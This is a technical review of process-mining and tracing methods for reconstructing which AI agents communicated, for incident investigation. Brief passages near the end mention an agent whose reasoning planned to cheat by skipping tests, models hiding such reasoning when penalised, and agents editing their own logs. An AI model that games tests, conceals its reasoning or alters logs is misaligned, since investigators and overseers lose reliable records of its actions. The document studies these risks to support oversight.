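| 2020 | 220 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 200 | 0.75 | 0.19 |

Inductive Miner's best precision was higher than Agent Miner's on eight of the nine logs, although its net was also larger on seven. When we compare the smallest net each algorithm produced, Agent Miner's was smaller on five logs and Inductive Miner's on four. A small net is not always useful, however. Inductive Miner's smallest net for the 2012 log replayed all of it, but with a precision of only 0.06, which means that the net also allowed a lot of behavior that was not in the log.

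Picking the best net from ten settings overstates how well both algorithms perform, so Tour and colleagues also tested whether the averages differed. They ran the test with activities as labels and again with the agent's name added to each activity. The next table shows the number of logs on which each algorithm was significantly better.

| Labels | Measure | Agent Miner better | Inductive Miner better | No significant difference |
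|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Size | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Activity | Recall | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Activity | Precision | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Agent and activity | Size | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent and activity | Recall | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Agent and activity | Precision | 0 | 1 | 8 |

On average, Agent Miner's nets were never significantly smaller, and with activity labels they were significantly larger on every log. The gain in precision seen with the invented clinic mostly disappeared. Agent Miner's clearest advantage is in recall when the labels include the agents. An investigator would want this version, because a model that can replay more of what named agents did is useful for checking an account of events against the log.

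Tour and colleagues read these results more generously. When a comparison shows no significant difference, they say Agent Miner "provides additional value" because it delivers models of the agents and their interactions on top of a combined net of similar quality. That is a fair argument for the extra models, but it isn't evidence that the combined net is better. The lack of a significant difference also doesn't prove that the nets are equal in quality.

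They also compared Pareto fronts. A net is on the Pareto front for two measures, such as recall and precision, if no other net does better on one without doing worse on the other. Three pairs of measures, nine logs and two kinds of label make 54 fronts. Of these, 36 contained nets from both algorithms, 15 contained only nets from Inductive Miner, and 3 contained only nets from Agent Miner. All six fronts for the 2018 log were among the 15. Running both algorithms would therefore usually give an analyst a wider choice of models, which is a more modest result than the clinic suggested.

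### When the wrong model scores higher

A model's fit to the log can mislead an investigator. In one possible model of the example log, C waits for R whenever R takes part. The model replays both recorded interaction traces and allows no others, so its recall and precision are both 1.00.

In the true model, R works in parallel with C and T. R's search can come at any of four points between P's assignment and P's report, so case 1 could have produced traces such as P, R, C, T, C, P and P, C, R, T, C, P. Including the trace of case 2, the model allows five interaction traces, and the log contains two of them. Recall is still 1.00, but precision is 2/5 = 0.40.

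The model with the false link scores much better. The entropy-based measures would give different numbers but the same ranking, because the true model allows every trace that the false one does, plus three that are not in the log. An analyst who picks the model with the best scores would wrongly conclude that R handed its work to C. With thousands of cases, the other orders might appear in the log and remove the difference in scores, but an incident often leaves only one case of interest.

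The invented clinic contains a similar ambiguity. In the process Tour and colleagues describe, d1's prescription leads to both the tests and the therapy, which are independent of each other. The first patient in the paper's sample of events has tests with d4, then therapy with d3, then another check with d1. Tour and colleagues say the testing agent "passes the work" to the therapy agent, although the therapy doctor in that process needs nothing from the testing doctor. The paper also presents two different interaction nets for the same twenty events, as alternative accounts of how the agents could have interacted, and the events alone are not enough to determine which is right.

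The evaluation could not catch such errors. Tour and colleagues had no background knowledge of whether agents drove the processes in the nine public logs. They assumed that the data came from systems of agents and that the field naming the worker identified an agent instance. They measured how well the nets matched the logs, but had no separate record of who had dealt with whom. For the clinic process, which they had designed themselves, they reported size, recall and precision but no score for the links.

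Tour listed both difficulties among the risks to the project, noting that public datasets might be unsuitable and that the usual quality measures might not assess models of agents fairly. Tour suggested synthetic data as one remedy for unsuitable datasets. It would help with links in particular, since whoever writes a simulation can record every real exchange in it.

This difficulty isn't limited to Agent Miner. *From Event Logs to Governed Action* (2026), a research agenda for the field, cites work on causal process mining which found that directly-follows relations can mislead when the analyst ignores domain knowledge and the relations between the things events refer to. In case 1, such knowledge would include a record that C's code drew on P's assignment and not on R's findings, but Agent Miner can't take such a record as input.

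### Using Agent Miner on AI agents

Agent Miner attaches only one agent to each event, which Tour and colleagues acknowledge as a limit. This matters for logs of AI agents because a message has both a sender and a receiver, and the algorithm can record only one of them. The analyst can log sending and receiving as two events, but the algorithm will still infer the contact from their order and ignore the receiver's name in the message, which is some of the best evidence in the log.

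Step 2 also discards timing evidence because it keeps only the first event of each stretch. Tour and colleagues suggest also using the last event to find out how long agents worked and when they interacted. If case 1 contained a second event showing that R's search finished at 09:10, the investigator would know that C, which started coding at 09:06, had not waited for the finished findings. However, the published algorithm would treat that second event as the start of a new stretch by R, making the map less accurate.

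The definitions assume that no two events have the same timestamp, which is often untrue of real logs. The assumption that an agent does one thing at a time is also doubtful, because an AI agent can start several tool calls at once. The order in which the results arrive would then look like a pattern in that agent's behavior. Agent Miner also needs every event to belong to a case, and AI logs may not record this.

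The filtering used in the evaluation would suit an investigation poorly. Tour and colleagues kept only cases that followed the more common sequences, with a cut-off of 80% for five of the logs and, to save computing time, 10% for the other four. Most of their settings also dropped infrequent activities. This makes sense for studying how an office normally runs, but after an incident, the case that matters may be the only one of its kind. The investigator should therefore run the algorithm without filters or, better, use a filtered model to represent normal work and examine the cases it cannot replay.

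Tests on AI agents are scarce. *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (Kirchdorfer, Rebmann and colleagues, 2026) notes that data-driven work on agents in business processes relies on a generic notion of an agent and does not specifically use language models. *Agent Behavior Mining* (Vu, Körner and colleagues, 2026) points out the same gap in the data format that Tour's line of research proposed for agent systems, which stores an agent's role and organisation but has no place for its reasoning or the cost of each model call.

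Vu and colleagues designed a format that records these details and works with ordinary process-mining tools. Analysts can use it alone or with the earlier format. Vu and colleagues tested it on a simulated coffee shop where four AI agents handled orders, stock, drinks and complaints. Eighteen practitioners used the system and produced 371 cases, some with deliberately induced failures. The researchers displayed the result as a plain directly-follows graph, with no separate nets for the agents. It showed the order agent delegating to the stock agent 191 times and to the customer service agent 66 times.

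Their format makes delegation a separate type of event, much like the reassignments that some business logs record. In case 1, such events would supply the missing link from P to C and give the investigator good reason to doubt the link from R to C, whichever algorithm draws the map.

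## How do process-mining methods handle messages, shared resources and parallel work?

Agent Miner builds a separate model of each agent, but it infers contacts between agents from the order of their turns, so it keeps the false link R→C in case 1 of the example log. Other methods take the contacts from a pattern the analyst supplies, from message records, or from files and tickets that several agents used.

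### One model per agent, joined by a pattern

*Discovering Process Models for Multi-Agent Systems from Event Logs* (Nesterov, 2022) proposes a method called compositional discovery. The analyst filters the log by agent, runs an ordinary discovery algorithm on each agent's log, and then joins the resulting nets through an interface pattern. This pattern is a small Petri net that specifies only how the agents interact.

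Filtering removes the problem that parallel work caused for Agent Miner. If R searches twice while C and T are busy, R's own log contains "search, search", whatever the others did in between. In an example from Nesterov, Inductive Miner was run on the unfiltered log of two interacting agents. The resulting net could replay the whole log, but it allowed one agent to take a certain step after any of three actions, while the system that generated the log allowed that step after only one of them.

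In an interface pattern, a message passes through a place called a channel. The sender's transition puts a token in the channel, and the receiver's transition cannot fire until the token arrives. Two agents that act together share a single transition. Nesterov provides twelve patterns, including a single message, a message with a reply, and a race in which an agent accepts only one of several incoming messages. An agent's net can replace that agent's part of the pattern only if it refines the part, meaning that it adds detail without changing how the agent interacts with the others.

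Nesterov proves that the joined net is sound if the pattern is sound and every agent's net refines its part of the pattern. The joined net can also replay the whole log if the pattern can replay the interactions and each agent's net can replay that agent's log.

The pattern has to come first because combining sound nets does not always produce a sound system. Suppose one agent sends a message and then waits to carry out a joint action, while the other can choose a branch on which it never collects the message. Each net works by itself, but together they can get stuck. Nesterov therefore accepts only patterns already known to be sound and relies on experts to propose them. The log must also show which activities involve other agents. *Using Interface Patterns for Compositional Discovery of Distributed System Models* (Nesterov and Lomazova, 2017) describes an earlier version of the method,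 which relied on an expert in the same way and was tried on 3,000 simulated traces.

The analyst would have to design a new four-agent pattern for case 1, because eleven of the twelve existing patterns involve two agents and the other involves three. A correct pattern would have the channels P→R, P→C, R→P, C→P, C→T and T→C. The joined net would then include the missing links P→C and R→P and drop the false link R→C.

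But the analyst could also draw a pattern in which P gives the whole job to R, and R passes its findings to C. That pattern is sound too, and the joined net can replay case 1 just as well. The method is more useful for ruling out accounts. For example, a pattern in which R waits for C's code would fail, because R's search comes first in the log.

Nesterov tested the method on twelve artificial logs, one for each pattern, each containing between 88,068 and 182,452 events. He generated each log by adding detail to the pattern to build a reference net, then simulating that net. To measure how clearly a discovered net showed the interactions, he counted the pairs of activities by different agents that had only silent transitions between them. Nets that Inductive Miner discovered from the unfiltered logs had roughly 6 to 31 times as many such pairs as the reference nets. The compositional nets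 always had the same number as the reference nets.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method was given the pattern Nesterov had used to build the reference net. Precision against the log would not have identified the better structure, since the nets discovered directly were more precise on seven of the twelve logs.

In one experiment the method rejected the true pattern. The agents exchanged two messages in parallel, but the log contained too few of the possible orders, so Inductive Miner produced a model in which the messages always came one after the other. The agents' nets then didn't match the true pattern, and Nesterov replaced it with a sequential one that they did match. An investigator who did the same would have a sound model that fits the log but misdescribes the interaction. Tour and colleagues point out that the tests used only synthetic data, so this error occurred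 even under favourable conditions.

### Inferring the channels from the log

A later method, presented by Sherstyugina and Nesterov (2023) in *Discovering Process Models from Event Logs of Multi-Agent Systems Using Event Relations*, is meant to work without the expert. It compares each activity of one agent with each activity of another. If one always comes before the other in the cases that contain both, there may be a channel between them. Many of these relations follow from others because each agent's own activities also have an order, so the method keeps only those it cannot derive from the rest. For agents that work in loops, it counts sends and receives instead.

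The researchers ran the method on seven of Nesterov's artificial logs and compared the number of channels it inferred with the number in the reference nets. Of these evaluations, this one comes closest to checking inferred links against ground truth.

| Interaction in the simulated system | Real channels | Channels found |
|---|---|---|
| One message | 1 | 14 |
| Parallel messages | 2 | 33 |
| Alternative messages | 2 | 26 |
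| Message and reply | 2 | 10 |
| Parallel messages with replies | 4 | 39 |
| Alternative messages with replies | 4 | 34 |
| Repeated exchange | 3 | 5 |

The method found 161 channels where there were 18. The paper gives only these two counts, so it is unclear how many of the 18 real channels were among the 161. Even if all of them were, the precision would be 18/161 ≈ 0.11.

Yet the resulting nets were more precise against the log than the reference nets on six of the seven logs, for the same reason that the false model of the example log scored higher than the true one. Sherstyugina and Nesterov attribute the surplus channels to the limited number of orders in a finite log. They expect larger logs to help and suggest using frequencies to discard some candidates.

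Like the α-algorithm, the method would draw R→C in the example log.

### Recorded messages, resources and joint activities

If the software records what agents send and receive, the analyst does not need to guess which agents exchanged messages. *Cross-organisational Process Mining from Message Logs* (2026) shows how to obtain such records when no single organisation sees the whole process. It converts each message in the logs of message service providers into two events, an output event at the sender and an input event at the receiver.

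Benzin and Rinderle-Ma's *Collaboration Miner* uses this kind of information. It distinguishes four types of collaboration and translates each into part of a Petri net, called a collaboration Petri net.

| Type of collaboration | What the events must record | Form in the net |
|---|---|---|
| Message exchange | Types of message sent and received | A place between the sending and receiving transitions |
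| Handover of work | The same | The same, but the receiving transition comes first in the receiver's net |
| Resource sharing | Resources used | A place with a token for each available unit; transitions take a token and return it |
| Activity execution | More than one agent on the same event | One transition that the agents' nets share |

Every event also needs an activity and at least one agent. The algorithm has four steps:

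1. Collect the agents, message types and resources in the log, and note which activities send, receive or use them.
2. Filter the log by agent and discover a workflow net for each.
3. Create the places for messages and resources, and identify the activities that agents perform together.
4. Join the nets, with one common start and one common end.

One of the healthcare logs contains all four types. For instance, a hospital's surgical department plans imaging and sends the X-ray department a photo form, and the surgical and cardiovascular departments hold a joint consultation.

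Suppose that the software in case 1 had recorded messages, and that R delivered its findings in a shared file called "notes", which P opened to write the report. The log would also contain the following information.

| Event | Agent and activity | Sends | Receives | Shared file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | P: plan | | | |
| e2 | P: assign | search task, coding task | | |
| e3 | R: search | | search task | writes notes |
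| e4 | C: code | code | coding task | |
| e5 | T: test | fault report | code | |
| e6 | C: fix | repaired code | fault report | |
| e7 | P: report | | repaired code | reads notes |

From case 1 alone, the Collaboration Miner would create five message places, one each for P→R, P→C, C→T, T→C and C→P. This restores the missing link P→C. The false link R→C disappears because no message or resource connects the two agents. The search task, the coding task and the code count as handovers because each starts the receiver's work.

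Entering the file as a resource only partly restores the link R→P. The net then connects R's search with P's report, but the connection has no direction. Either agent could use the file first, so the net would allow R to search after P had reported. Counting only links with a direction, precision is 5/5 = 1.00 and recall is 5/6 ≈ 0.83.

The method also depends on complete records and specific labels. If a log records agents sending a type of message but never records anyone receiving it, the Collaboration Miner leaves that type out. This avoids inventing a recipient, but a link may then be missing from the model only because the log is incomplete. The method also identifies messages by type, so a vague label can merge distinct messages. If P's two assignments were both of type "task", they would share one place, P's assignment would put a single token there, and only one of R and C could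 start.

Benzin and Rinderle-Ma tested the method on 26 logs. Twelve were Nesterov's, ten came from simulated processes between organisations, and four recorded real work across hospital departments. They compared it with three other techniques, using Inductive Miner throughout. The Collaboration Miner's nets could fully replay all 26 logs and had the highest precision, or tied for it, on 15. On the hospital logs, their precision ranged from 0.79 to 0.99. Colliery, which does not cover shared resources or joint activities, scored 0.18 to 0.25 on the same logs.

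These figures again measure fit to the log. The researchers compared the discovered nets with the models that had generated 17 of the artificial logs, but only by precision and size, not link by link. The hospital results also concern departments rather than individual staff.

The researchers left Agent Miner out of the comparison because it cannot handle joint activities and assumes that every change of agent is a handover, which was false in all 26 logs. They tried to run it anyway but got no output.

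The Collaboration Miner has three limits that matter for AI agents. It needs a log that someone has already merged from its sources and sorted into cases. It also assumes that each agent takes part only once in a case, so an analyst would have to list six copies of a tester as six agents. Finally, it does not cover publish/subscribe communication, in which one agent posts a signal that any number of others can pick up, as on a message board. Benzin and Rinderle-Ma found only one discovery technique that covers it, by Corradini and colleagues. The Collaboration Miner also does not guarantee soundness.

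### Events that belong to several objects

All these methods still assign each event to one case. Berti, Koren and colleagues (2023), in *OCEL (Object-Centric Event Log) 2.0 Specification*, describe a format without that restriction. An object can be an order, a file, a machine or a worker, and an event can relate to any number of objects. The relations form a set

*E2O* ⊆ *E* × *Q* × *O*

where *E* is the set of events, *O* is the set of objects, and *Q* contains qualifiers, which are labels for the part an object plays in an event. In the specification's example, a qualifier separates the organiser of a meeting from the other participants. An investigator could use qualifiers in the same way to put the sender and the receiver on a single message event, which Agent Miner's log format does not allow.

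Forcing such data into single cases, known as flattening, causes two kinds of error. The first is convergence, which *An Event Data Extraction Approach from SAP ERP for Process Mining* (2021) describes as the same event appearing in several cases, so that event counts include it more than once. The second is divergence, which *A Framework for Object-Centric Predictive Monitoring of Collaborative Processes* (2026) describes as the interleaving of unrelated behaviour in one case. The false link R→C results from divergence, since R's search and C's coding are adjacent only because both belong to case 1.

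Tickets would prevent this error. Suppose P opened one ticket for the search and another for the code, and the assignment and the report relate to both. The search ticket has the sequence P, R, P, and the coding ticket has P, C, T, C, P. Direct succession within each ticket gives P→R and R→P from the first, and P→C, C→T, T→C and C→P from the second. These are the six real links, so precision and recall are both 1.00. The improvement comes entirely from the tickets, so if the log wrongly related C's coding to the search ticket, the false link R→C would return.

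We can use the shared file to infer the direction that the Collaboration Miner could not determine. The log would contain the relations (e3, writes, notes) and (e7, reads, notes), and a write by R followed by a read by P is evidence for R→P. These relations also show whether P opened R's findings before writing the report, which the original log did not. If the software logs every access to the file and no relation links C to "notes", that is good evidence that C did not get the findings from the file.

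Objects can also connect agents that never share a case. Suppose another agent, W, is working on a third request and opens "notes" at 11:00. R and W appear in different case traces, so no count of handovers or shared cases could link them. But the file's history shows that R wrote to it, then P read it, then W read it. Information could have passed from R to W, although neither addressed the other and W may not know that R exists. A ticket that several agents comment on can connect them the same way.

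Direct succession is unsuitable when R writes to a shared file and then P and W read it in turn, because it would link P to W although P only read the file. A better rule connects each read to the earlier writes whose content was still in the file at the time. Applying it requires a record of the file's versions, because if P had replaced R's text before W read the file, W would have received P's text instead. The OCEL format can store the reads and writes, but the analyst has to supply the rule.

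The choice of objects matters as much as the choice of case. Benzin and Rinderle-Ma's comparison included an object-centric discovery algorithm that treated the agents as objects. Its nets connected the agents only at joint activities and otherwise let them run in parallel, with no channels for their messages. These nets could fully replay 23 of the 26 logs but were usually the least precise in the comparison.

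OCEL 2.0 can also relate two objects directly, for example to record that one agent reports to another, but these relations have no timestamps. According to *Towards a Simple and Extensible Standard for Object-Centric Event Data (OCED)* (2024), analysts mostly use relations between objects for filtering and querying, and relations between events and objects for discovering models. If P created R during the task, logging the creation as an event related to both agents would therefore be safer.

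### The methods compared

The last column of the table below concerns links between agents. A model's fit to its own log does not count as a check.

| Method | Required input | Kind of link recovered | Did anyone check the links against ground truth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handover counts | Case, agent and order of events | One agent acted directly after another | No; managers recognised the broad pattern |
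| Handover counts for causal pairs | The same, plus dependencies between activities | An agent's activity depends on another agent's earlier one | No |
| Working-together measure | Case and agent | Two agents acted in the same case | No |
| Reassignment counts | Recorded reassignments | One worker transferred a task to another | No; the invoice log had no reassignments |
| Grouping messages into conversations | Messages with sender, receiver and reply tags | Roles exchanged messages | In one demonstration, which recovered the protocol correctly |
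| Agent Miner | Case, agent, activity and order of events | Turns passed between agents, including parallel turns | No |
| Compositional discovery by Nesterov | Agent, activity and order of events, plus an interface pattern | The interactions in the pattern | Only by number, and the analyst had supplied the pattern |
| Channel inference by Sherstyugina and Nesterov | Agent, activity and order of events | One agent's activity always came before another's | Only by number: 161 channels found, 18 real |
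| Collaboration Miner | Case, agent and activity, plus messages, resources or joint activities | Messages, handovers, shared resources and joint activities | No |
| Object-centric event log | Events with relations to files, tickets or messages | Agents used the same object, even in different cases | No; the specification defines a data format |

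## How do the logs of AI agents differ from business IT logs?

The methods described so far need a case, an activity, an agent and a time for every event, and the more accurate ones also need messages or a record of the files agents used. Business software usually stores the case, activity and time in fixed fields, because a company needs them to track its orders. Developers log AI agents largely to find faults and control costs. These logs often contain details that business logs lack, such as the text an agent wrote, but may have no usable case number or agent name.

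### Spans and parent pointers

Much of the software that logs AI agents records spans. A span is a record of one operation, such as a call to a language model. It has an identifier, a start time, an end time and a list of attributes. Most spans also have a parent pointer, which holds the identifier of the operation that started this one. The pointers join the spans of one run into a tree, and every span in the tree has the same trace identifier.

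The technique comes from distributed tracing, which engineers use to follow a request as it passes between services. When one service calls another, it sends the identifiers along with the request so the second service can attach its spans in the right place. If the identifiers aren't sent, the second service starts a new tree, and nothing in the spans connects the two trees. A missing pointer is therefore weak evidence that two agents had no contact.

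The April 2026 version of *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, part of the open tracing standard OpenTelemetry, lists eight operations, including `chat` for calling a model, `execute_tool` for using a tool, `create_agent` and `invoke_agent`. The span for invoking an agent can include the agent's name and identifier, the model and a conversation identifier. None of the eight operations is for sending a message from one agent to another.

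These conventions are not final. Boyu Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026, still labelled "Development", and had made no official release from it by 21 August. The newer text also covers workflows, planning and memory operations, and calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to tools.

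The field names in OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI agent logs change between versions. Greptime (2026) lists changes in five consecutive releases, including a new name for the field that identifies the model's provider. OpenTelemetry told existing logging software to keep producing the older format unless the user chose the new one, so an investigator may find both in the same set of logs. Some tools use rival conventions such as OpenInference, which predates OpenTelemetry's, according to Kubernetes' *Observability in Agentic Networking*.

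### One delegation as a set of spans

*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents llmmas-otel, a tool that adds spans for messages between agents. In the paper's running example, a planner sends a plan to a coder. P's assignment to C in case 1 of the example log would look much the same.

| Span | Parent | Start | Type | Agent | Main attributes |
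|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | none | 09:00 | session | | session: case 1 |
| s2 | s1 | 09:00 | segment | | name: planning |
| s3 | s2 | 09:00 | agent step | P | step: 1 |
| s4 | s3 | 09:00 | model call | P | model, request number, hash of the input |
| s5 | s3 | 09:02 | send | P | from P, to C, message m1, hash of the message |
| s6 | s1 | 09:05 | segment | | name: coding |
| s7 | s6 | 09:05 | agent step | C | step: 1 |
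| s8 | s7 | 09:05 | receive | C | from P, to C, message m1, hash of the message |
| s9 | s7 | 09:06 | model call | C | model, request number, hash of the input |

The message identifier m1 connects C's step to P's step, since it appears in both the send span and the receive span. C's step does not itself point to P's step, but the tool can also record the relation directly by sending the tracing identifiers with the message.

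These spans are much better evidence of delegation than the rows of the original log. The send span shows that P made the assignment, and the receive span shows that it arrived. Matching hashes (short codes computed from a text) show that the message did not change on the way. The last span shows that C then called its model, but not that P's message was part of the input. To check that, an investigator would need the prompt itself, because the input hash covers the entire prompt and would differ from the message's hash even if the prompt repeated the message word for word.

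R would receive its search task in a separate message, and no span would connect R with C, so the false link R→C would have no support. This holds only if the developers marked every exchange, because llmmas-otel records only the points in the program that they choose. Seyedghorban and colleagues tested how much artificial delays at these points slowed the runs, but not whether the spans captured every exchange.

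If standard OpenTelemetry spans show agent B's span inside agent A's, an analyst can tell that B ran while A was running, but not whether A deliberately gave B the work. *Add gen_ai.agent.invocation.trigger attribute to invoke_agent spans*, an April 2026 proposal by the developer Krishnachaitanyakc, describes this problem and proposes a new attribute to record whether another agent started the run. It lists signals from five agent frameworks that could supply this information. Some are explicit, such as a call to a tool that transfers the task to another agent. In the framework AutoGen, however, the signal is a group chat manager's choice of the next speaker, which may mean only that it was that agent's turn to speak.

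Reading the tree too literally can produce a poor map of which agents communicated. Suppose the program running P also starts R, C and T, so their spans all lie inside P's. A literal reading then gives P→R, P→C and P→T. Only P→R and P→C are real, so precision is 2/3 ≈ 0.67. Recall is 2/6 ≈ 0.33, because the tree omits the exchanges between C and T and the results that R and C sent to P.

### Capture at the system boundary

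Logging software can also monitor an agent from outside. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes one such system, AgentSight, which matches an agent's prompts with events in the kernel, the core of the operating system. It uses eBPF, a Linux facility for running small monitoring programs inside the kernel. A gateway between agents and outside services, like the one Mishra and Sharad use, can similarly record tool calls. The Kubernetes proposal also defines spans for proxies and gateways.

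Boundary capture doesn't rely on the agent's own code, so it can record a file access that the developers didn't think to log. But it shows only which process opened the file, not which agent the process was running for. If a single process runs all four agents of the example team, an access by R looks the same as an access by C.

AlSayyad and colleagues also object that such systems record little about what an agent was trying to do. Their tool, AgentTrace, logs from inside the agent by wrapping its methods so that each call leaves a record. It also saves prompts and replies, and uses OpenTelemetry to record requests to websites, databases and file systems. Shared identifiers link all these records.

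### How many logging methods record communication?

In their November 2026 survey of 90 studies, Wang and colleagues compare 16 methods for logging AI agents and name five that capture communication. Four of these record communication between agents. ReDel records messages and relationships in teams whose agents can create other agents, Mishra and Sharad's method keeps delegation identifiers, a method by Pathak and colleagues records the sending and receiving agents, and llmmas-otel records messages as described above. The fifth, ProMCP, follows a tool call from the agent's host program to the tool's server. The survey counts this as communication because the call crosses a boundary between components, but it is not contact with another agent.

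The survey found that existing methods record individual calls to models and tools much more consistently than exchanges between agents. Even with detailed records of what each agent did, an investigator still needs something that links one agent's records to another's. Logs also commonly contain inputs, outputs and running times, but less often the agent's reasoning or the permissions it acted under. Permissions matter when an investigator wants to know who authorised a harmful step.

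Wang and colleagues also found that most methods log from inside the agent's software, while a smaller group logs from the boundary. They cite only two that do both. Combining the two would be valuable for reconstruction, since the inside logs can contain the agent's name and the boundary logs can record accesses that the inside logs missed. These are all research methods, and the survey left out industrial documentation, so commercial products may do better or worse.

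### Cases, activities and names

In a business system, every event concerning an order usually carries the order's number. The nearest equivalents for AI agents are trace, session and conversation identifiers, which different programs use differently. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, programs need to record a conversation identifier only when one is available. *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans (map tags to gen_ai.conversation.id)*, a proposal for the web publishing system Drupal, describes the result of having no standard. The software encoded the relations between AI calls in tag prefixes, and every tool that displayed the calls had to decode the prefixes to rebuild the groups. An update then introduced a prefix that no existing tool read.

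A bad choice of case can hide every link between agents. If each agent in case 1 had its own conversation, and the analyst used the conversation as the case, the seven events would form four cases with one agent in each. Handover counts, the working-together measure and Agent Miner would then show no contact between agents. Grouping by something broader, such as a shared API key, would put unrelated agents in one case and add false links. Object-centric logs don't require the analyst to pick a single case.

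Activities raise a similar problem. Business software has a fixed list of activities, such as "approve invoice", whereas much of what an AI agent does is free text, such as a prompt or a terminal command. The analyst can use OpenTelemetry's operation names instead, but these are very general. If R searches and T tests using tools, both activities become `execute_tool`, and the Hamming distance between the two agents falls from 2/7 to 0. If the analyst uses the full text, almost every activity occurs only once, so a discovery algorithm has nothing to generalise from.

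*LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2026) uses six fixed event types to make logs from different agent frameworks comparable: the start and end of the application, the start and end of an agent's work, a call to a model and the use of a tool. These types suit the paper's purpose of detecting failures in real time, but none of them is for messages between agents. An investigator would have to find those messages in the text of the model calls.

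A language model could read that text and assign more specific labels, such as "test" or "fix". Wang and colleagues warn that records with the same label may still mean different things, and that structuring the same evidence again can produce different labels. Handover counts for causal pairs are particularly sensitive to this because they rely on knowing which activities depend on which others. If a link matters to the investigation, the analyst should check that it still appears under a different labelling, and keep the original text so that others can check too.

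Agents' names are also less stable than those of office staff. An AI agent may run for only a few minutes, alongside many copies of itself. OpenTelemetry has a field for the agent's identifier, but its example is the identifier of a saved OpenAI assistant, which can serve any number of runs. A log can therefore follow OpenTelemetry's convention without distinguishing between agent instances.

Some software records no agent names. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, says that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code sets a conversation identifier but no agent names. That identifier can identify the instance if each instance has its own conversation. A name that an agent picks for itself, for example on a message board, is a poor substitute because two agents can pick the same name and one agent can change its name halfway through.

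A change of name distorts the counts even when no one means to deceive. Suppose C restarted after the test in case 1, and the software logged the fix under C2. The exchange between C and T would become two one-way links, C→T and T→C2, and the subcontracting score for C and T would drop from 1/7 to 0. Treating all copies of the coder as one role would restore the score, but it would bring the drawbacks of grouping agents by type.

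### What reached an agent

In a business IT log, when one worker hands a case to another, the second worker normally takes the next recorded step. AI agents can pass information to each other without leaving this pattern in the log. The software around them may copy one agent's output into another's prompt, or one agent may write to a file or memory store that another reads much later. Succession counts, which measure how often one agent acts directly after another, miss these contacts.

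The best evidence of what reached an agent is the complete input to its model. If C's input contained R's findings, the link R→C was real. If investigators have all of C's inputs and the findings appear in none of them, C almost certainly never received them, at least in a recognisable form. OpenTelemetry has a field for this input, but recording it is optional. Boyu Wang explains that prompts and outputs often contain private or business data, and that operators must decide what to capture and how long to keep it.

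Earlier versions of the conventions recorded each message as a separate event. According to Greptime, long conversations then produced a flood of events that were painful to query and correlate. The current field holds the chat history that the model received, so the same message can appear in the input of every later call. Counting every appearance would record one contact many times, so only the first appearance in each agent's input should count as an arrival.

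A model's input is a more reliable record of what an agent saw than a tool's output. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that leaves a bug in place because it sees only some of the errors the terminal printed. A log of the terminal would include messages that never reached the model. AgentTrace records reads and writes of data but stores summaries of queries and responses, which may not show which version of a file an agent read.

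Full inputs can also make a map too dense to be useful. In a group chat where each of four agents posts something and every agent receives the whole history, all 12 possible links represent real communication. The map would be correct, but it wouldn't help establish who gave work to whom.

### Reasoning text

Some models write out their reasoning before they act, and business logs have nothing comparable. AgentTrace saves this text if the model separates it from the answer. Boyu Wang notes that OpenTelemetry's agent spans do not expose a model's private reasoning.

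An agent's reasoning can help when the order of events doesn't settle whether a link exists. If C's reasoning in case 1 mentioned only P's assignment, this would be evidence against the link R→C. If C had written that it was waiting for R's findings, the investigator would have good reason to look for a message or file missing from the log.

It is still better to treat an agent's reasoning as a lead than as proof of contact. Ezell and colleagues describe an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent's reasoning contained a plan to cheat by skipping tests. They also cite a finding that penalising models for such reasoning can lead them to hide the behaviour, so innocent-looking reasoning doesn't show that an agent did nothing wrong.

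When a log doesn't contain an agent's reasoning, some analysts try to reconstruct it. The Watson system does this from the agent's inputs and outputs. Wang and colleagues point out that the result is an inference, not something the agent produced. An investigator should not cite it as a record of why the agent acted.

### Logs that agents can edit

An AI agent with access to a terminal may be able to edit its own log, whereas an office worker normally cannot rewrite the database that records who approved an invoice. AgentTrace, for instance, writes some of its records to local files. It only adds to these files, but an agent with the right permissions can run another program that changes them. Altered transcripts also complicated the investigation of the July 2026 attack.

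All the methods described so far assume that the log is complete and accurate. If T deleted its only event from case 1, C's coding and fixing would appear next to each other, and both links between C and T would disappear. Parent pointers can help reveal a deletion, because the remaining spans may point to a span that no longer exists. A missing span alone doesn't prove tampering, since operators often discard some spans to save storage (sampling). Copies on a system that the agents cannot reach, such as a gateway's own log, provide a stronger check.

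### Few repetitions

The Dutch invoice log contained 4,988 cases of much the same process. An AI incident may provide only one case, and the same agents might do the task differently next time.

The tests of llmmas-otel show how much runs can vary. Seyedghorban and colleagues used ChatDev, a framework in which agents with different roles write software together. They ran 30 programming tasks five times each, first normally and then with a one-second delay on a single message. The delay lengthened the runs by an average of 59.2 seconds, but the median increase was 6.6 seconds, so a minority of runs slowed down far more than the rest. Some of this may be ordinary variation, because two runs of the same task can take different courses even without the added delay.

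Variation between runs can also be useful evidence. The survey by Wang and colleagues includes methods that compare repeated runs to work out which steps need a fixed order. Such comparisons could help with case 1. If C sometimes started coding before R had searched, the coding did not require R's findings. That would make the link R→C less likely but would not rule it out, because C could still have used the findings in the one run that caused harm.

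### What developers should keep, and what EU law requires

Ezell and colleagues ask developers to keep three kinds of information and share them with investigators on request: activity logs, system documentation and access, and details of the tools the agent used. Existing incident databases seldom contain this information because reporting is voluntary and an agent's reasoning or browser history can be sensitive.

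The documentation can matter as much as the log. It would cover the system prompt (the developer's standing instruction to the model) and the scaffolding (the code that assembles the model's inputs and passes its outputs to tools). In case 1, the scaffolding might show that the software never copies R's findings into C's prompt, which would rule out one route from R to C even if nobody had saved the prompts. Tool documentation would show whether C had permission to open the file where R stored its findings.

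The proposal by Ezell and colleagues focuses on why an agent failed. To reconstruct coordination, investigators also need the logs of agents that did nothing obviously wrong, because one of them may have supplied information that another agent used. Operators would have to keep the logs of all these agents, and of any shared files or message boards, for the same period.

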